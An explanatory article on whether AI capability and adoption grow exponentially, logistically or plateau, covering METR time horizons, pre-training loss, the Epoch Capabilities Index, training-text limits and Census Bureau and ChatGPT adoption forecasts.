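# Is AI capability growth exponential, logistic or plateauing, and what would a shortage of training text change?

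## What exponential, logistic and plateauing growth mean

Charts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually plot a measure of each model's ability against its release date, and many rise steeply. Companies, governments and investors who plan around AI have to judge whether the line will keep climbing at the same proportional rate (exponential growth), will slow down and approach a ceiling (logistic growth), or has already begun to level off (a plateau).

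The best-known chart, from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), tracks the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by testing models on software tasks that skilled people have also done. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs of a slowdown or an acceleration.

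A common reply to such charts is that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", or S-shaped curves. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that this is technically true, since every process meets some limit, but calls it an annoying talking point. The complaint is fair, because a forecaster needs to know whether growth will end next year or after another thousandfold rise, and the slogan doesn't help with that. Readers of METR's data also disagree about when the curve bends. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve whose turning point has already passed, while METR's own S-curve fits had put it far in the future.

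### The two formulas

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal period:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

Here t is time, x₀ is the value at time zero, e is the constant 2.718…, and r is the growth rate, which means the quantity is always growing at r times its current size per unit of time. The doubling time depends only on r and equals the natural logarithm of 2 divided by r, or about 0.693/r. The formula sets no upper limit on the quantity.

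For its whole series of models, from GPT-2 onwards, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days, which works out at a factor of about 3.6 a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from roughly seven months instead, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and projects a rise of more than a thousandfold within six years. With seven months exactly the factor is about 1,250; with 196 days it is about 2,300. So a difference of 17 days in the doubling time nearly doubles the six-year projection. (The paper calls this rise AI becoming more "capable". Strictly, what grows is the length of task.)

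Logistic growth starts out almost the same way and ends at a ceiling:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the proportional growth rate while the curve is still far below K, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing. At t = t₀ the exponent is zero and the denominator is 2, so the curve is at half its ceiling. At any moment the proportional growth rate is r(1 − L/K), or r times the share of the ceiling still unused. The standard example is an epidemic, in which cases multiply freely while almost everyone can still catch the disease, then spread more slowly as infected people meet fewer people who can still catch it.

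The table below shows an exponential curve and a logistic curve. Both start at 1 with r = 0.693 a year, so the exponential doubles every year. The logistic has a ceiling of 65 and an inflection point in year 6.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential, in doublings since year 0 | Logistic, in doublings since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 4 | 3.7 |
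| 6 | 64 | 32.5 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 52 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 61.2 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 12 | 6.0 |

After four years the logistic is only 19% below the exponential. Ordinary measurement error can hide a gap that small, so it is seldom possible to distinguish the two curves from early data. Four years later the exponential is almost five times as high as the logistic. The logistic is also symmetrical, gaining 19.5 in the two years before its inflection point and the same amount in the two years after. Real slowdowns need not be symmetrical. The Gompertz curve, another commonly used S-curve, approaches its ceiling much more gradually than it leaves its floor.

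### What a logarithmic axis does

The last two columns of the table describe what a reader sees on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. METR's data need such an axis. If an ordinary axis showed Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours as ten centimetres high, GPT-4's 4 minutes would be about half a millimetre high, and everything before 2025 would look flat.

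On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Logistic growth, which is S-shaped on an ordinary axis, has no inflection point on a logarithmic one. Its slope falls from the start, slowly at first, and the curve flattens as it approaches the ceiling. By year 6 in the table, the slope is half its initial value, so a doubling at that pace would take two years instead of one. The sign of a slowdown on a logarithmic chart is therefore a straight line that starts to flatten, which means the doubling time is getting longer. A line that curves upwards means growth is faster than exponential.

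Any two points on the chart give a doubling time, but not always a reliable one. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 180 times GPT-4's 4 minutes. That is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months, which is faster than the average over the full series. But Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, which gives a doubling time anywhere from 5.6 months to 3.5. Lee concluded that nobody could yet say whether the apparent acceleration was real.

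A plateau is a period in which a measure stays nearly flat although effort continues. It has no formula, and some plateaus end. A measure can plateau because it has reached the top of a logistic curve, because the best models already answer almost every test question correctly, or because a developer has had two years of poor results. The definition requires continued effort because a flat line is not evidence of a limit if nobody was training larger or better models.

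### Inputs, returns and capability

A chart of AI progress involves three curves that people often confuse. The first is the growth of inputs (money, chips and training data) over time. The second is the capability that developers get per unit of input. The third is capability over time, which results from the other two and is what METR's chart shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* makes much the same division, into the inputs to research, the process that converts them, and the resulting improvements.

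A made-up example shows why the division matters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that it doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024 for the most advanced models. Doubling every six months multiplies compute by four each year. Suppose a capability index gains 10 points whenever compute grows tenfold. The index then rises by about 6 points a year, in a straight line, while compute grows exponentially. A person who calls AI progress exponential and a person who calls it linear may both be right, if the first means compute and the second means the index.

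Now let chips run short, so that compute doubles only once a year. The index slows to 3 points a year, although a tenfold increase still buys 10 points. Or let compute keep its old pace while the return on it falls by half, to 5 points for each tenfold increase. The index again slows to 3 points a year. On a chart of capability the two bends look identical, and they call for different forecasts: in the case of the chip shortage more chips would restore the old pace, whereas with falling returns the same chips would buy half of what they used to. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs the other two curves as well. (Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute, are the usual tool for estimating the returns.)

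The curves can also offset each other. If better methods raise returns just as an input runs short, the curve of capability over time may not bend.

### How a language model is made

Most of the models on these charts are large language models, programs that predict text. Their makers first split text into tokens, units that average a little less than one English word. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The arithmetic needed for each token is proportional to the number of parameters, so training compute grows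 roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Developers who want to use more compute generally want more text too.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the stage after pre-training as drawing out the model's latent abilities through prompting, further training on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it according to how well it did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Its best-known products are reasoning models, which learn, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's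 first reasoning model was o1.

Developers track pre-training with the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its own code. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. That increase looks small given how much more capable GPT-4 is, which suggests that capability can't be read directly from the loss.

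In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a stronger warning that pre-training loss can miss capability gains, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks and which has no fixed maximum. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. Loss alone would therefore have suggested a plateau while capability was rising rapidly. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the losses come from one company's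 code and the scores from a competitor's in-house index, but this is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap at nearly equal loss.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.8 would have taken about three and a half years, but OpenAI had models below 0.8 by November 2026. Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and for 2026 they do support him.

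It is less clear whether the slow years before that were a plateau. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know it is true. OpenAI likewise credits the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems' help with the work. If gw is right, the slow years reflected one company's difficulties rather than a limit of the method. The loss must have a floor, since no model can predict text with certainty, but OpenAI does not know where it is. It expects progress in the loss to look slower near the floor, even as each small reduction brings a larger improvement in ability.

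### Why the supply of text matters

The logistic formula has a ceiling, K, but doesn't specify what causes it. Anyone who forecasts a slowdown has to identify the cause, and the limited supply of text is an obvious candidate. More money can buy more chips because factories can make more, but people write only so much text, and pre-training on ever more tokens draws on that finite stock.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much training text contributes to progress. They took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With compute held fixed, better data raised capability as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The gains from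 data came from broader collection and from better extraction and filtering, so they reflect both quantity and quality. The largest training run used about 10^19 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26, according to IT之家, but a run of that size would be ten million times larger than Patel and Han's largest. Their ratio may not hold at such a scale.

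A shortage of text would first slow the growth of training inputs. Capability growth would slow as a result only if developers could not compensate by getting more out of each token or by using training that needs no new human text, such as much of the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

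## Choosing a measure of capability

A slowdown in AI, whether from a shortage of training text or another cause, would have to show up on some measure of capability. The shape of growth depends on which measure is used. The same series of models can trace an S-curve on one measure, a straight line on another and an exponential on a third, and all three can be correct.

### One ability, three shapes

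Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each is better than the last by the same amount, called a step. Three people measure the models. The first gives every model the same test, on which the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the questions, both counted in steps. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. The first model starts three steps below that point. The second person keeps an index that rises 10 points with every step. The third measures time horizons in a field where a task becomes one step harder each time its human working time doubles.

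| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Test score | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 100 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 110 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 120 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 130 | 32 minutes |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 140 | 64 minutes |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 150 | 128 minutes |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 160 | 256 minutes |

The test score gains 23 points in the third year, 23 in the fourth and only 7 in the sixth. It follows a logistic curve exactly, with a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point in year 3. The index rises in a straight line, and the time horizon doubles every year. Someone who saw only the test scores would forecast a plateau, although the models are improving as steadily as before. The date of the inflection point also depends on the test, and would fall in year 5 if the questions were two steps harder.

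All three measures put the models in the same order. They disagree about how much better each one is than the last.

### Percentage scores and saturation

The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* rightly criticises Ethan Mollick, a management professor, for drawing exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks, since such curves must eventually pass 100%. On GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human professionals, the fitted curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April. The essay then mistakenly treats the S-shape of the scores as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores had climbed from about 12% to 94%, and the latest eight models all fell below the exponential curve. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because,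 as the table shows, scores near the maximum flatten whether or not ability does.

Near the maximum score, chance also starts to hide real differences. On a test of 200 questions, the step from year 2 to year 3 adds 23 points, about five times the standard error of the difference between two such scores. A step after year 6 would add only 3 points, less than twice the standard error. Researchers call it benchmark saturation when the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them.

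*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study that introduced the time-horizon chart, reports that individual benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly. The study adds that benchmark designers often select questions that current models get wrong, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Scores on such a test start low by design, so forecasters can't use a low first score to predict how long the test will take to saturate.

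Benchmarks vary a lot in how long they stay useful. In Mollick's chart of Humanity's Last Exam, which begins in October 2024, no model had reached 40% by March 2026. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, four models spread over several years scored below 10%, and then Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 raised scores sharply within a month. METR's tasks stopped being useful fastest. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 at the end of January 2026, and its progress report for February already described the new set as "nearly saturated". Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In their account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring the models is becoming more difficult.

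### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins with tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 included 66 that take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and 97 broader software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One of the longer tasks is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and another is to make a trading program run 30 times faster (8 hours).

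Kwa and colleagues collected times for more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had no such times for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths themselves.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. A program scores every attempt, and METR turns the score into a pass or a fail, with the threshold set at human performance. The result is a long list of passes and fails, each with a task length beside it. To this list METR fits a logistic regression, separately for each model:

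P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers the regression estimates. The value of β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original study and still completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes the horizon incorrectly, as the longest task a model can complete, but then gives the procedure correctly. The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI works on them. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that longer horizons might just mean that people run the models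 for longer. More running time may well help a model pass harder tasks, but it isn't part of the formula.

METR plots the horizons against release dates only after these steps. The chart doesn't cover every model; *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

The logistic curve in the regression shows how a single model's success rate falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer. It is unrelated to logistic growth, which describes change across a series of models over time. Every model can have a logistic success curve while the series of horizons grows exponentially, as in the last column of the table.

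The 50% threshold is a convention, and stricter thresholds give much shorter horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole success curve, which predicts 96% success on five-minute tasks, 5% on eight-hour tasks, and a 99% horizon of about two minutes. The 99% horizon is only an extrapolation, because Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

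In the original study the gap was wider, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. But the doubling times were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days. If all models' success curves are about equally steep, a stricter standard divides every horizon by about the same factor, which lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a two-hour job needs the 80% horizon, but either horizon can be used to study the shape of growth.

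### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests, estimates difficulty from test-takers' answers. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, choosing the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The formula for the test score in the first example is the simplest version of this model.

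The method can compare models that have taken no test in common. Say model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 73%. The formula puts B one step above A. On a harder test, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C one step above B. C is therefore two steps above A.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

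C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits these values together. Adding a harder benchmark can extend the scale, so the index need not flatten when models saturate one test.

The index has no natural zero. Adding 50 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every α by ten. So a model at 150 is not 25% more capable than one at 120. Equal gaps on the index do have a meaning, but it depends on the formula's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. If scores on the newer benchmarks follow some other shape, the difference may appear in the fit as a change in how fast models are improving.

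A time horizon is easy to understand because it is in minutes and hours, but measuring it requires knowing how long tasks take people, and few benchmarks report this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked roughly fifteen well-known tests of AI agents and found that only GAIA reported a clean human time for each level of difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulties from models' answers, as item response theory does, and found that they rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, so models' results can be used to infer human times for a new benchmark that lacks them. With this method, the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's figure for the full series.

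### Human time as a guide to difficulty

The straight line in *BRIDGE* and the exponential column of the table rest on the same assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by an equal step. The most careful test of this assumption on METR's data is in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026).

A reanalysis of results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models replaced the straight line between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall. The fitted curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly harder for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere the curve was close to straight. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

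A flexible curve always matches the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that had not been used to fit it. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The curve was more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, though, the improvement was within the margin of error.

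Eight attempts at the same task give less information than eight independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, as METR's regression assumes, about 60% of the combinations of model and task should show all passes or all fails, but 83% did. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so more runs of the same tasks add little, and only more tasks would help.

Most of METR's result still holds. Across the suite's full range of tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well, and Nguyen and Fithian say that they don't challenge the exponential trend. They also estimated the models' abilities without converting them into minutes, and after a change of scale their estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart, on its logarithmic axis, therefore works rather well as an index of ability. The horizons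 are less reliable when read literally as minutes, mainly for models of the GPT-4 era.

The curve may have other flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where the studied suite ends. Results from METR's newer, longer tasks will be needed to tell whether a doubling beyond that point means the same as a doubling below it.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder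 tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, criticizes the 80% horizons more harshly and thinks they are about ten times too long. He argues that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty. He probably overstates the error, because METR's regression uses runs on both easy and hard tasks, so variation in difficulty already flattens the success curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Still, the size of the disagreement is a good reason to treat 80% figures as rough.

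### No natural unit of capability

More fundamentally, nobody has shown that a unit on any measure in this section represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but ten ECI points, or a doubling of the time horizon, may represent different amounts of capability at different levels. Without a constant unit, "capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning. Anyone can stretch or compress the scale while keeping the models in order, and this can turn an exponential into a straight line or an S-curve, as it did in the table.

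If capability were proportional to hours, the half-year between GPT-5 (3 hours) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would have added three times as much capability as all AI progress up to GPT-5, which hardly anybody believes. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is two doublings. That is more plausible, but plausibility is the only argument for using the logarithm.

A task's length in hours also depends on who is timed doing it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The AI models did as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

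*The “Length” of “Horizons”* goes further and denies that difficulty is a function of time at all. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. This is convincing for single achievements, but METR only needs tasks that take people longer to be harder for AI on average, within one kind of work. That tendency was strong in the original study, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success between tasks. The objection has more force outside software. As Nguyen and Fithian recount, METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates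 of AI agents?* (2025) also notes that all of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, which is where reinforcement learning works best.

The objection rules out statements about the shape of capability in general, but not statements about a named quantity. Data can settle whether the length of software task that models complete half the time doubles every seven months, once it is clear which tasks and whose working hours count. The same is true of thresholds. Kwa and colleagues asked when that length would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, partly because new employees start to become useful at around that point. Redrawing the axis does not change whether a forecast of that date is correct.

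## Reading adoption figures

Adoption is easier to interpret than capability because it has a natural unit. Each firm that starts using AI adds one to the count, which can't exceed the total number of firms. Growth in adoption must therefore eventually slow, whereas the length of task a model can complete has no comparable limit.

The ceiling may be well below 100%, though. Some firms have no use for AI. People without internet access can't use a chatbot, so the ceiling rises as access spreads. Prothom Alo's *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না* reports a Microsoft estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI between April and June 2026. The figure for Bangladesh was 8%, and about four in ten households there have no internet user.

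### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The economist Zvi Griliches gave the classic evidence in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed each year in many American farming districts, giving each district its own starting date, speed and ceiling. Profit explained much of the difference between districts. Seed companies entered first where they expected the best sales, and farmers switched faster and more completely where hybrids raised their earnings most. Griliches found each ceiling by trying different values until the transformed data fell roughly on a straight line, which worked because many districts had nearly finished switching.

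In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers put more weight on differences between people. A few people try anything new, most wait until someone they know vouches for it, and some hold out for years. If adoption dates form a bell curve, the total number of adopters follows an S-curve over time.

Frank Bass (1969) turned the influence of earlier adopters into a formula:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

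F is the share of the eventual market that has already adopted, so 1 − F is the share still to come. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes p as innovation (people adopting for their own reasons) and q as imitation (people adopting because others have). If p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, the remaining customers adopt at a rate of 3% a year at the start and 23% a year once half the market has adopted. Growth peaks after about six years, when 46% of the market has adopted. After that, the fall in the number of remaining customers slows growth more than imitation speeds it up. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic one, with q as the growth rate.

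Two studies of household solar panels show how much the results depend on when the forecaster fits the curve. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted data that ran past the inflection point, which it dated to January 2023. The fit was very good, and the parameter p was practically zero, so the plain logistic was enough. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model to an early-stage market whose data had not yet formed an S-shape. The Bass forecasts of new adopters were wrong by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how households decide to buy.

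### A forecast from the Census Bureau's survey

AI use among American firms is also at an early stage. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share that said yes was about 18% in November 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and about 22% by the end of July 2026.

To project a logistic curve from these two figures, a forecaster converts them to log-odds:

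ln(s / (K − s))

If adoption is logistic, the log-odds ln(s/(K − s)) rise in a straight line, where s is the share of firms using AI and K is the ceiling. They reach zero when adoption is half the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rose from ln(18/82) = −1.52 in November to ln(22/78) = −1.27 in July, an increase of 0.25 in eight months. At that pace, they would reach zero in about 40 more months, so half of all firms would be using AI near the end of 2029.

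With a ceiling of 50%, the log-odds were −0.58 and −0.24. At that rate they reach zero in only six more months, which puts the halfway point, now 25% of firms, in January 2027.

The two figures can't show which ceiling is right, since a logistic curve with any ceiling above 22% can pass exactly through both. Another year of data would hardly help. The two curves predict 29.1% and 28.2% for July 2027, a gap of 0.9 percentage points, and the survey share sometimes moves by more than that in two weeks, as when it fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between 25 January and 8 February 2026. The gap becomes clear only later, when the curves predict 47% and 39% for July 2029.

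Both forecasts have already turned out too low. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the whole series, which stood at 17.3% on 16 November 2025 and 24.6% on 4 October 2026. The two curves had predicted about 23% for early October. Repeating the calculation with the exact figures brings every date forward:

| Assumed ceiling | Halfway level | Halfway date from 18% and 22% | Halfway date from 17.3% and 24.6% |
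|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | December 2029 | December 2028 |
| 75% | 37.5% | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| 50% | 25% | January 2027 | October 2026 |

A straight line through the log-odds of all 24 results in that period, with a ceiling of 100%, gives early 2029.

The series shows no sign of a ceiling so far. The share rose by 2.5 points between mid-November and mid-April and by 4.8 points from then until early October. It accelerated more than an exponential curve between the same endpoints, which would have risen by 3.2 and then 4.1 points. Part of the acceleration may have come from a change in who responded, because the U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample every year. Collection from the previous sample ended on 26 July 2026, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

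Evidence other than the adoption curve itself can narrow the range of possible ceilings. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. A ceiling of 40% is therefore already too low for large firms, but it might still hold for small ones, which make up most of the firms counted.

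Firms' plans are another guide to future adoption. TechInformed describes a working paper in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. But these plans cover only six months, so they are little help in estimating a ceiling years away.

Few researchers have fitted diffusion curves to AI use, as *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) notes, and those who try have little data. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine annual results from a McKinsey survey of companies. The fitted growth rate was 0.25 a year, but the curve explained only 70% of the variation, a poor fit for a series that mostly rises. For AI agents, the paper chose a rate of 0.85 instead. Adoption takes about 18 years to go from 10% to 90%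 of its ceiling at a rate of 0.25, and about five years at 0.85, so the forecast depends largely on the choice of rate.

*Predicting future insurance markets* describes the common remedy of borrowing parameters from a similar product that has already spread. For AI, it is hard to decide which product is similar. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six, and that newer technologies have generally spread faster.

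### When the question changes

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about using AI "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok notes that the share of firms using AI this way rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the next result was 17.3%. A forecast based on the last old figure and the first new one would have been for half of all firms to be using AI by the end of February 2026, but the actual share was 18%.

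Responses to the older question had also prompted a false, or at least premature, alarm about falling adoption. Willison recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, which showed the share among the largest firms slipping from about 14% to 12%. On the broader question, the share for the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Nobody can know how the old series would have continued, but a lasting decline is hard to reconcile with that rise.

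In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The new wording may have confused some respondents, though nobody has established that it did. A drop of 0.4 points that coincides with a change in wording is poor evidence that adoption has peaked.

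Surveys that count different groups disagree even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with two others. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Even within the Census data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Each figure may be sound, but the difference between any two of them would not measure growth.

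### ChatGPT's weekly users

ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects a second series, OpenAI's occasional announcements of ChatGPT's weekly users. The number was 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and just over 1 billion at the end of August 2026. Growth slowed markedly, from about 300 million in the six months before October 2025 to only 200 million in the ten months after it.

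A forecaster could have fitted a logistic curve at that point. The last three of those figures are about ten months apart, and three evenly spaced points determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling. That ceiling is 1.04 billion weekly users, which would have left ChatGPT little room to grow. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI was already citing 1.2 billion by late September, so the forecast would have failed within about a month.

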